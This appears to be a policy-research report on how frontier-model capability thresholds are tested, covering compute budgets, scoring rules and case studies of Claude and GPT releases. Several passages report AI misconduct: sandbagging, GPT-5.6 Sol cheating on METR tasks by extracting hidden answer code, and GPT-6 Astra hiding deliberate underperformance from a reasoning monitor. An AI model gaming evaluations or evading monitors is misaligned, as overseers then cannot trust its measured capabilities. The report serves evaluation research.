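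For a threshold, what an attacker could realistically do matters more than whether training elicited a capability or created it. Suppose the cut-off is 60%, and an open model scores 50% without refusals, 58% after training on public biology questions, and 66% after training on a specialist laboratory's private records. If the threshold concerns novices, the 66% score doesn't count unless the laboratory shares its version, because novices couldn't do that training themselves. If it concerns well-resourced teams, the score does count. But such a team might get the same result from any similar open model, so this model's uplift over the alternatives could be small even though the trained version is dangerous.

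A threshold document should list the model modifications it covers. Without such a list, two teams that reported 58% and 66% could disagree about whether the first had missed an ability or the second had tested a different model.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave more cautiously than in normal use, or it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on correct answers can sometimes recover the missing performance, but not reliably. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports positive results from such training, but warns that models built to underperform unless given a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being built to. The study used only ten specially prepared models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often such a team would detect sandbagging.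 A low score is therefore weaker evidence of low capability if the model's written reasoning mentions a test, or if the model does much better on similar tasks that look like ordinary work.

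## Setting the compute allowed per attempt

A model with good tools and no refusals can still fail a test because it runs out of tokens. Evaluators limit the tokens, turns, hours or dollars for each attempt to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 these limits rarely changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post on joint work with Irregular, explains that earlier models lost track of long tasks and recovered badly from mistakes, so larger budgets mostly increased spending without improving results. More recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

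### From a score to a curve

AISI's June 2026 paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, replaces the single score with a cumulative success curve, which gives a model's score at every budget up to the limit. For run i, let s_i be the final score. On most benchmarks this is 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the model has used when it first reaches that score. The curve for one run is

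S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The model's curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ S_i(t).

Suppose a model attempts a task five times. It succeeds after 1 million tokens in one run, after 4 million in another and after 30 million in a third, and fails in the other two. Its score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 30 million. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would report 40%. Runs with a high limit also give the score at every lower limit, so no further runs are needed.

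To check whether a model was still improving when its budget ran out, the researchers compare its score at the limit, or cap, with its score at half the limit:

g_cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

g_cap is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 57% at 25 million tokens and 60% at 50 million has a g_cap of 3 / 0.301, or about 10. The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off if g_cap is below 1.

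The paper covers 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, and seven benchmarks, but only two models were tested on all seven. Six models were tested on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The cyber results come from earlier AISI tests, in which ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, and five attempted the cyber range "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions, always with a simple scaffold.

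### Large gains in cyber, mixed results elsewhere

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a model counts as "still improving" if it gains only 0.3 points over the last doubling of its token budget. Each model had 355 runs (71 tasks, five times each), so two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough.

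AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. With the 2.5 million token limit that AISI uses to compare models over time, an evaluator would have recorded all of these tasks as beyond the models' ability.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results on AISI's ranges by up to 59%. This relative increase is consistent with Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 9.8 to about 16 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", a gain of about 18 percentage points in the share of steps completed. Unlike fine-tuning or building a better scaffold, raising the budget takes no particular technical skill, so the gain is available to novices who can pay for the tokens.

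The March study of the ranges found no plateau. The June paper, which includes a newer model, found that three of the five models were still improving on "The Last Ones" at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the skills to go further. Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the top score. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model is weak or that it has nearly completed the test, and evaluators need the score to tell which.

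Results on the other benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
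| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

Larger budgets produced the same small gain on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but for different reasons. Models hardly improved on HealthBench even with over 600 times the usual budget, whereas the larger budget on SWE-Bench Pro was less than twice the usual one, which was already generous. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who started at 1 million tokens would therefore have concluded that compute matters a great deal in programming.

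None of these benchmarks measures help with biological or chemical weapons. HealthBench is perhaps the closest in subject, while Humanity's Last Exam is closer in form to the question sets that developers use in biology. Their results conflict on whether a small compute budget is enough, so a developer can't assume it will be for a biology test.

### Who can tell whether an answer is right

In the five non-cyber benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the best answer determined the score. In half of the runs, the software showed the model whether each answer was correct or how many points it had earned. In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A separate AI model ended a run when at least three submissions amounted to the same answer.

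Repeated submissions raised success on all five benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where trying again added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It helped a little on SWE-Bench Pro, where the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

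Scoring a run by its best answer overstates what a user would get unless the user can recognise that answer. Models sometimes reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one, especially on HealthBench. In the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks when the researchers scored only the first or last answer.

In the cyber tests, the software notified every model when it had completed the task but gave no hints about partial progress. Many real attackers have at least this much information, because they can see whether an exploit has given them control of the target. Even an intruder on a monitored network learns whether an attempt worked, though at the risk of detection.

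Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive than in cyber. A novice who follows a model's advice may wait days for the result, use up materials and still not know which step went wrong. A biology test with instant feedback would therefore give the model an advantage that few attackers have. Most cyber attackers do get feedback, so leaving it out of a cyber test would put the model at an unrealistic disadvantage.

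Feedback can also make a test meaningless. A four-statement question in the Virology Capabilities Test has 16 possible answers, so a model that learned the result of each submission could always solve it within 16 tries. A ten-statement question has 1,024 possible answers, and 999 submissions would cover nearly 98% of them. AISI removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

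Evaluators also have to decide whether to use a token budget for one long run or split it across several short ones. With the same total tokens, ten short runs scored 28 points higher than one long run on HealthBench and 19 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the difference was only 3 points. The researchers did not make this comparison for the cyber tasks, but splitting the budget would probably be a mistake on "The Last Ones". No model has finished that range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million would probably all fail, while one run of 100 million might succeed.

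### Why newer models gain more

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates progress between models into reach (how many tasks a model can solve in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). On the capture-the-flag tasks, the researchers' estimates imply that the share of tasks within reach was about 49 percentage points higher for the newest of the ten models than for the oldest. The newest model also solved the tasks within its reach about 22 percentage points more often, using about a quarter as many output tokens.

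A test with a small token budget can show that a newer model is more efficient, but it misses much of the increase in the range of tasks the model can solve. The newly solvable tasks tend to be hard and often take many tokens. An older model that has made a mistake gains little from another 10 million tokens, while a newer one may use them to find the mistake and finish the task. A fixed budget can therefore miss a growing share of what each new model can do.

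Allowing more tokens per attempt greatly lengthens estimated time horizons. AISI estimates that one recent model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is very uncertain because no task in the suite is that long.

Progress between models also looks faster at the larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every three months (4.7 / 1.6 = 2.9). This conversion is rough because the estimates cover different periods. A developer that schedules retests by the slower trend could wait too long.

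Newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Two models' scores on a handful of tasks may therefore be weak evidence of which would benefit more from a larger compute budget.

### Models that stop early

A large budget makes no difference if the model stops before using it. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two open models up to 2,000 turns on each task in ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for known flaws. Both models stopped by themselves in more than 90% of runs, often after writing that further progress was impossible.

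The researchers then had the scaffold tell the models to keep going. On 21 of the easier tasks, one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, improved its score from 32.4% to 53.3%. Its score reached 67.0% when the scaffold also cleared its working record after repeated attempts to stop and had it note the conclusions behind those attempts as unproven. The limit was 2,000 turns for all three scores.

The gains did shrink as the runs went on. The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 of the test's 16 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Evaluators should therefore report how much of the budget a model used as well as the limit. If most runs end early, the limit is a poor measure of how much effort went into the attempts.

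### When more spending does not help

The March study found no plateau on the ranges, but other data show one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, reports that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it covers. It estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute at the time of use. AISI's cyber results show diminishing returns per dollar even where there is no plateau. Success rises by about the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each gain costs twice as much as the one before.

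*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) set budgets in dollars and compared attack with defence. The attack tasks were 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and the defence tasks were 31 questions about two past break-ins, which the models had to answer by searching security logs. The researchers ran most models with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then worked out how the models would have scored if each attempt had ended at $0.80.

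| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, $0.80 | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

In defence, the models that spent the most did not score highest. Opus 4.8 had the best score for a total of about $29, while DeepSeek v4 Pro spent about $72 and scored 77.8%. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit to $4.20 added less than a point. Kassianik and colleagues think that extra money often pays for more searches after a model has already missed the important clue. Memory may also explain why extra spending helped so little, since more tokens don't help a model recall an answer. Without any tools, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each earned at least half the available points on these old, public questions.

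All three models in the table improved at attack with more money. GPT-5.5 improved least because it had already solved almost everything for under $0.80. Capability thresholds concern attacks, so the defence results are a poor argument for testing with small budgets. They are more relevant to how much the same models help defenders. The results also don't cover much higher spending, because the study's limit of $2.10 is a fraction of what AISI allows.

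A larger compute budget also does not help if a model refuses the task, as Claude Fable 5 did in all 117 of its attempts at the attack challenges.

### An illustration: one model on both sides of the line

In an invented example, a company's threshold concerns an organised criminal group, and its cut-off is 50% on a private set of 40 hacking tasks. The company runs each task five times with a limit of 50 million tokens and uses the same runs to work out the scores at lower limits. Model A's score rises by 5 points each time the limit doubles, and model B's rises by 1 point.

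| Budget per attempt (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 34% | 44% |
| 5 million | 39% | 45% |
| 10 million | 44% | 46% |
| 20 million | 49% | 47% |
| 50 million | 55.6% | 48.3% |

Model A is 16 points below the cut-off at 2.5 million tokens, crosses it at about 23 million, and is well over it at 50 million. Model B is below the cut-off at every budget. A company that tested only at 2.5 million tokens would have cleared both models and worried more about B.

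Results up to the smaller budget give some warning that Model A might cross the threshold at the larger one. It scores 29% at 1.25 million tokens and 34% at 2.5 million, so its g_cap is 5 / 0.301, or 16.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens is a factor of 20, or 1.3 tenfold increases, so the predicted score is 34 + 16.6 × 1.3, or about 56%. The curve might flatten before then, so the prediction can't establish that the model is above the threshold, but it is a good reason not to rule the capability out.

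Both verdicts on model A are correct at their stated budgets. To choose between them, the company has to ask how much the criminal group would spend. If 50 million tokens cost about $10, the group can easily afford them, and 55.6% is the relevant score. At that price, the 200 runs would cost the company about $2,000.

### Choosing a budget from the attacker's costs

The $10 in the example is AISI's average cost per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular have published these figures:

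| Test | Limit per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" | 100 million tokens | About $80 |
| Irregular, easier challenges | 1,000 turns | Under $1 on average |
| Irregular, medium and most hard challenges | 1,000 turns | Up to $20 on average |
| Irregular, some of the hardest | 1,000 turns | Close to $100 |

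*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at $3,000 with GPT-5.5's prices and $5,000 with those of a Claude model, roughly 40 to 60 times AISI's figure. It applies a single price to every token in the limit, but an agent rereads its own record at every turn, and developers usually charge much less for reread text than for text the model writes. This probably explains most of the gap. AISI's figure also comes from a study of older models.

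The disagreement matters more for some attackers than for others. A later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. At that success rate, each completed attack would cost about $130 at $80 a run, or about $8,300 at $5,000 a run. A criminal group could pay either amount, but a lone novice might be able to pay only the lower one. Evaluating each new model with ten runs would cost $800 or $50,000.

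Attackers can also concentrate their money on one target. At $10 a run, giving one model five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks costs about $3,550. An attacker with the same sum could make 355 attempts at a single target, or fewer but much longer ones. An evaluator with a larger budget may therefore still test each task less thoroughly than an attacker would.

Irregular suggests choosing budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

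That budget suits a threat model in which the attacker has many interchangeable targets and moves on when one is difficult, but it can be too low for an attacker who wants one particular target. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. By their accounting, each additional success cost about $4.60. An evaluator seeking the lowest cost per success would have stopped at $0.80 and missed ten points of ability, even though $4.60 would not deter anyone with a serious target.

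The length of the task in the threshold can also guide the compute limit. AISI finds that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. By this estimate, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would be too low for a threshold about day-long attacks. But the estimate can be far off for a new model. Mythos Preview solved even AISI's longest tasks within that limit.

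An evaluator can combine these approaches by estimating the most that the attacker would spend on one attempt and running the model up to that amount, stopping earlier if its score levels off. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the budget beyond which a model stops completing new tasks. If the score is still rising at the attacker's limit, it can support a conclusion about that attacker but not about one with more to spend. A company whose threshold covers both novices and states would need to measure the score at two budgets.

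Forecasting from shorter runs could reduce the cost of testing. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the early part of runs on research and engineering tasks to predict later average scores. The typical error was 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 when assuming no further improvement. The paper's rule for stopping unpromising runs saved about a third of the running time but lost 2% to 3% of the score. That trade-off is reasonable for a model far below the cut-off but risky for one just under it. Late gains on a particular task are also harder to predict, because fewer models make them. On average, 83% of models improved on a task in the first stretch of the runs, but only 48% did in the last.

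Outsiders can't judge these choices unless evaluators publish the limit. AISI's researchers checked 61 papers, company documents and leaderboards that report results on the benchmarks AISI used, and 42 gave no token budget. Publishing the price and date of the runs matters too, because the cost of a given number of tokens tends to fall. A budget that only a well-funded group can afford when a model comes out may be affordable for a novice a year later, even if nobody has found a better way to use the model.

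## Deciding whether the threshold is crossed

After testing, a developer has to decide whether the scores show that the model has crossed the threshold. Evaluators can usually run the longest tests only a few times, so luck affects the results. The rule for counting successes can matter more than luck, and different tests often support different conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their reasoning on several models, and each decision depended partly on expert judgement.

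### What ten runs can show

AISI reports that GPT-5.5 finished 3 of its 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5 and about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, compares the two models directly, whereas overlapping intervals don't show whether they differ. If the models were equally capable, chance would split their nine combined successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing true success rates of 30% and 60%. At its figure of $80 a run, that would cost roughly $3,400 per model.

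The same caution applies to two checkpoints of one model. AISI reports that the newer Mythos Preview did better than the checkpoint it had tested earlier, and warns that later versions of a model can meaningfully change an estimate. The newer checkpoint also finished the second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. But with ten runs each, a rise from three finishes to six would not show that further training had improved the model. Even three finishes against none is weak evidence. If two equally capable models had three successes between them, one model would have all three about one time in five.

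A model that fails every test run may still be dangerous. If it fails all n runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 31% for ten runs. Evaluators would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 5%.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 5%. Evaluators who run it ten times have a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95^10). An attacker who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one. The most likely combination is therefore no successes in testing and at least one in the attack.

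This calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the model always succeeds on one network in 20 and always fails on the rest, repeated attempts against one target won't help, although an attacker with many targets will still find one the model can break into. A confidence interval also applies only to the test that produced it. A thousand runs of "The Last Ones" would measure the success rate on that network very precisely but reveal little about other networks.

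### How the scoring rule changes the result

Evaluators who repeat a task have to choose between the average result and the best one. For the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag task 16 times and recorded pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A task that the model solved once in 16 runs counts as 75% solved by the usual estimate of pass@12 (12/16), but only 6% solved when scored by single attempts. OpenAI used single attempts for CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because an attacker who fails repeatedly is easier to detect.

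In 2025 Anthropic faced the same choice with a set of creative biology questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when the best of 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answer was right. But for two long virology tasks it reported the best of five attempts, though an attacker might find it just as hard to pick out the best of five laboratory protocols.

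Refusals create a similar problem. OpenAI and a contractor wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical difficulties of making biological weapons, with a cut-off of 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.33%, or 90% if refusals count as successes. Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers.

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Score | Verdict at 80% |
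|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 63% | Below |
| Leave them out | 86% | Above |
| Count them as right | 90% | Above |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, while SecureBio excluded them when it tested Astra for the same card. OpenAI's rule gives an upper bound on the score, which suits a rule-out test. If a model scores below the cut-off even with credit for every refusal, answering those questions could not have put it above. A score above the cut-off is less informative because it may depend on that credit. Astra would have had to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly to reach 80%. It probably would have, given how well it did on the others, unless it refused mainly the hard ones.

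Scoring made a much larger difference in June, when METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
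|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, about a working week, Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. The ranking of models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

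Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut because one was available. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and would also make Sol look more capable than it is if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be part of the problem.

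METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns automated AI research. The time horizon, the most detailed measurement in the evaluation, therefore had almost no influence on the conclusion.

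Cheating is harder to define for a cyber threshold, since stealing hidden code from a test environment is itself a form of hacking. OpenAI tested Astra on both ExploitGym, where an exploit counts only if it uses the intended flaw, and ExploitBench, where running arbitrary code by any method earns full marks. On one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different published one it had learned about in training. That would be enough for an attacker with an outdated target, but it is poor evidence that the model could break into a fully updated system, which is what OpenAI's Critical threshold is about.

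### Claude Opus 4: too close to rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed its ASL-3 protections. Its policy at the time required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company ran its own tests only for biology, and they gave mixed results:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
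|---|---|---|
| Trial of people planning to acquire a biological weapon | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average, 22.1% | Above, like the previous model |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
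| Designing DNA orders that get past suppliers' checks | A workable design that evades several checks | Not met |
| Four sets of LAB-Bench questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Taken literally, the planning trial result was below the threshold, because the measured ratio was 2.53 and the cut-off was 2.8. Anthropic judged the result too close to the cut-off to rely on, and the trial's small size supports that judgement. The control group scored 25% ± 13% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, with 8 to 10 people in each group. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are confidence limits or standard errors, the range is wider.

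The same trial could have cleared the model or left the question open, but it could not have ruled the capability in. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative condition was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, the other group would have needed to score 105%.

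The model passed the rule-in cut-off on one of the virology tasks, scoring 83%, though this was the best of five attempts. Anthropic said the scores on the two tasks increased its concern, but it didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Red teamers from Deloitte found substantially more risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but they also found critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

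Anthropic published no rule for combining these results, unlike Amazon, which required its model to meet all four criteria. The decision on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much Anthropic left to judgement. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle zone where Anthropic's method called for further evaluation. Anthropic decided that the model didn't need ASL-3 protections, because participants in the planning trial scored only 1.70 times as high with it as without a model, and red teamers rated it similar to its predecessor. The trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, but Anthropic did not expect further testing to change the decision.

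When it released Opus 4, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections. It could remove them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Introducing the protections early also let the company test and refine them before it was sure they were necessary. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether developers' tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs make biological weapons.

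Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, a precise finding on CB-1 (non-novel weapons) would change little, because the company plans to maintain its existing protections anyway. CB-2 (novel weapons) requires harder judgements about how many of the critical errors in the Claude Mythos Preview trial a well-resourced team would catch, and which of Claude Opus 5.5's weaknesses are enough to keep it below the threshold.

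### GPT-5.3-Codex: passing tests that cannot prove the point

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and performing consistently. It matched each skill to a test and set a "canary threshold" for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

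OpenAI describes passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. The simulated networks, for example, had no defenders and less clutter than real ones. As in Anthropic's planning trial, the only possible verdicts were therefore "below" the threshold, for a model that failed any test, and "cannot rule out", for one that passed them all.

Even the first of these verdicts depends on an assumption, because failing a proxy task is reassuring only if nobody could cause the harm without being able to do that task (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *Declare and Justify*). OpenAI based its three skills on attacks by people, but a model might reach the same result by a different route, perhaps by making so many attempts that it didn't need to be consistent.

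Some of the evidence that separated GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor was very thin. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and later explained that the model lacked the required consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, the older model scored 87% and the newer one 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs out of 102. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about nine points either way. The two models also matched on capture-the-flag tasks. The tests on simulated networks may have separated them more clearly, but if the verdict depended on CVE-Bench, it could have been due to chance.

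OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, and the company's leadership review such results together with other evidence. Here the model's scores passed the canary thresholds, but the rule that such a model should get High safeguards was a judgement. *Model Evaluation*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports strong performance on individual tasks but no completed scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. It calls High "a conservative deployment posture", which refers to OpenAI's caution rather than the model's ability.

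### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra went through three stages in less than four weeks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, refers to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

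The change in wording followed new kinds of evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company worried that the model had seen the flaws, or discussions of them, during training. The company therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

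The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra as it attacked real software. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Astra worked with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

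The experts' check on the browser mattered because OpenAI's threshold concerns hardened systems. A benchmark that only recorded whether the attack worked would have counted the 29-hour result as a success on the intended target.

These tests can show that Astra has the capability, because it did what the threshold describes on real targets. One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, so the small number of targets matters less here than it would for a claim that Astra is safe. But it limits what the tests can show about how general the ability is. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI reports complete attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add other products, but none was fully hardened. OpenAI's experts had to judge whether all this amounted to "many". They had less to infer than with GPT-5.3-Codex, which nobody had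 shown attacking a hardened target.

OpenAI's biological decision on the same model was still precautionary. Astra exceeded the cut-offs on three of the four tests for the High threshold, if refusals count as successes. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative and is considering retiring them. It treats Astra as High because it has been unable to rule that level out, and adds that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". By contrast, OpenAI believes the model has reached the other level reported in Astra's card.

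The company also had to show that Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology, which covers, among other things, helping experts develop a highly dangerous new threat. It used four tests that involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments, and Astra scored below the cut-off on each. On one, which concerns the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, Astra scored 0.528 against a cut-off of 0.600, nearly identical to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. On another, which concerns how well coronaviruses enter cells, the best version of Astra scored 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75.

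Expert judgement enters this decision through the cut-offs, which OpenAI admits were difficult to set. For three of the tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and in one case also on a statistical baseline. If the cut-off for the first test had been 0.500, Astra would have exceeded it.

Treating a low score as evidence of low capability also assumes that the model tried. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions and hide it, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra underperforming in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't suggest that it held back on the biology tests, but it does mean that monitoring its written reasoning can't reliably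 rule that out. The cyber finding doesn't have this weakness, because a model can't fake a working attack on a real browser.

### What a precautionary designation buys

A precautionary designation lets a developer act before it has proof. If OpenAI had waited until September to tighten its controls, people and automated systems inside the company would have used Astra for more than three weeks under rules meant for a weaker model. The developer also has less reason to present an ambiguous result as evidence of safety, because it has already accepted the burden of the safeguards.

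That cost is real. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A developer should therefore have some idea of how likely a crossing must be to justify the safeguards. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, M the harm from leaving a dangerous model with too little protection, and F the cost of protecting a harmless one unnecessarily. Designation is worthwhile if

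p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should designate the model once p, the probability that it has crossed the threshold, exceeds 10%. A false alarm is much more harmful if designation would halt development. If it is as harmful as a miss, the developer should designate the model only when p exceeds 50%. The same evidence can therefore justify precautionary safeguards at one threshold and be too weak to justify a halt at the next.

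The phrase "cannot rule out" leaves the probability unspecified. A developer could use it whether it thinks the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is 1% or 40%. Neither Anthropic's explanation for Opus 4 nor OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex gives a probability. Any number would be partly guesswork, but it would show whether a decision reflected serious concern or only the limits of the tests.

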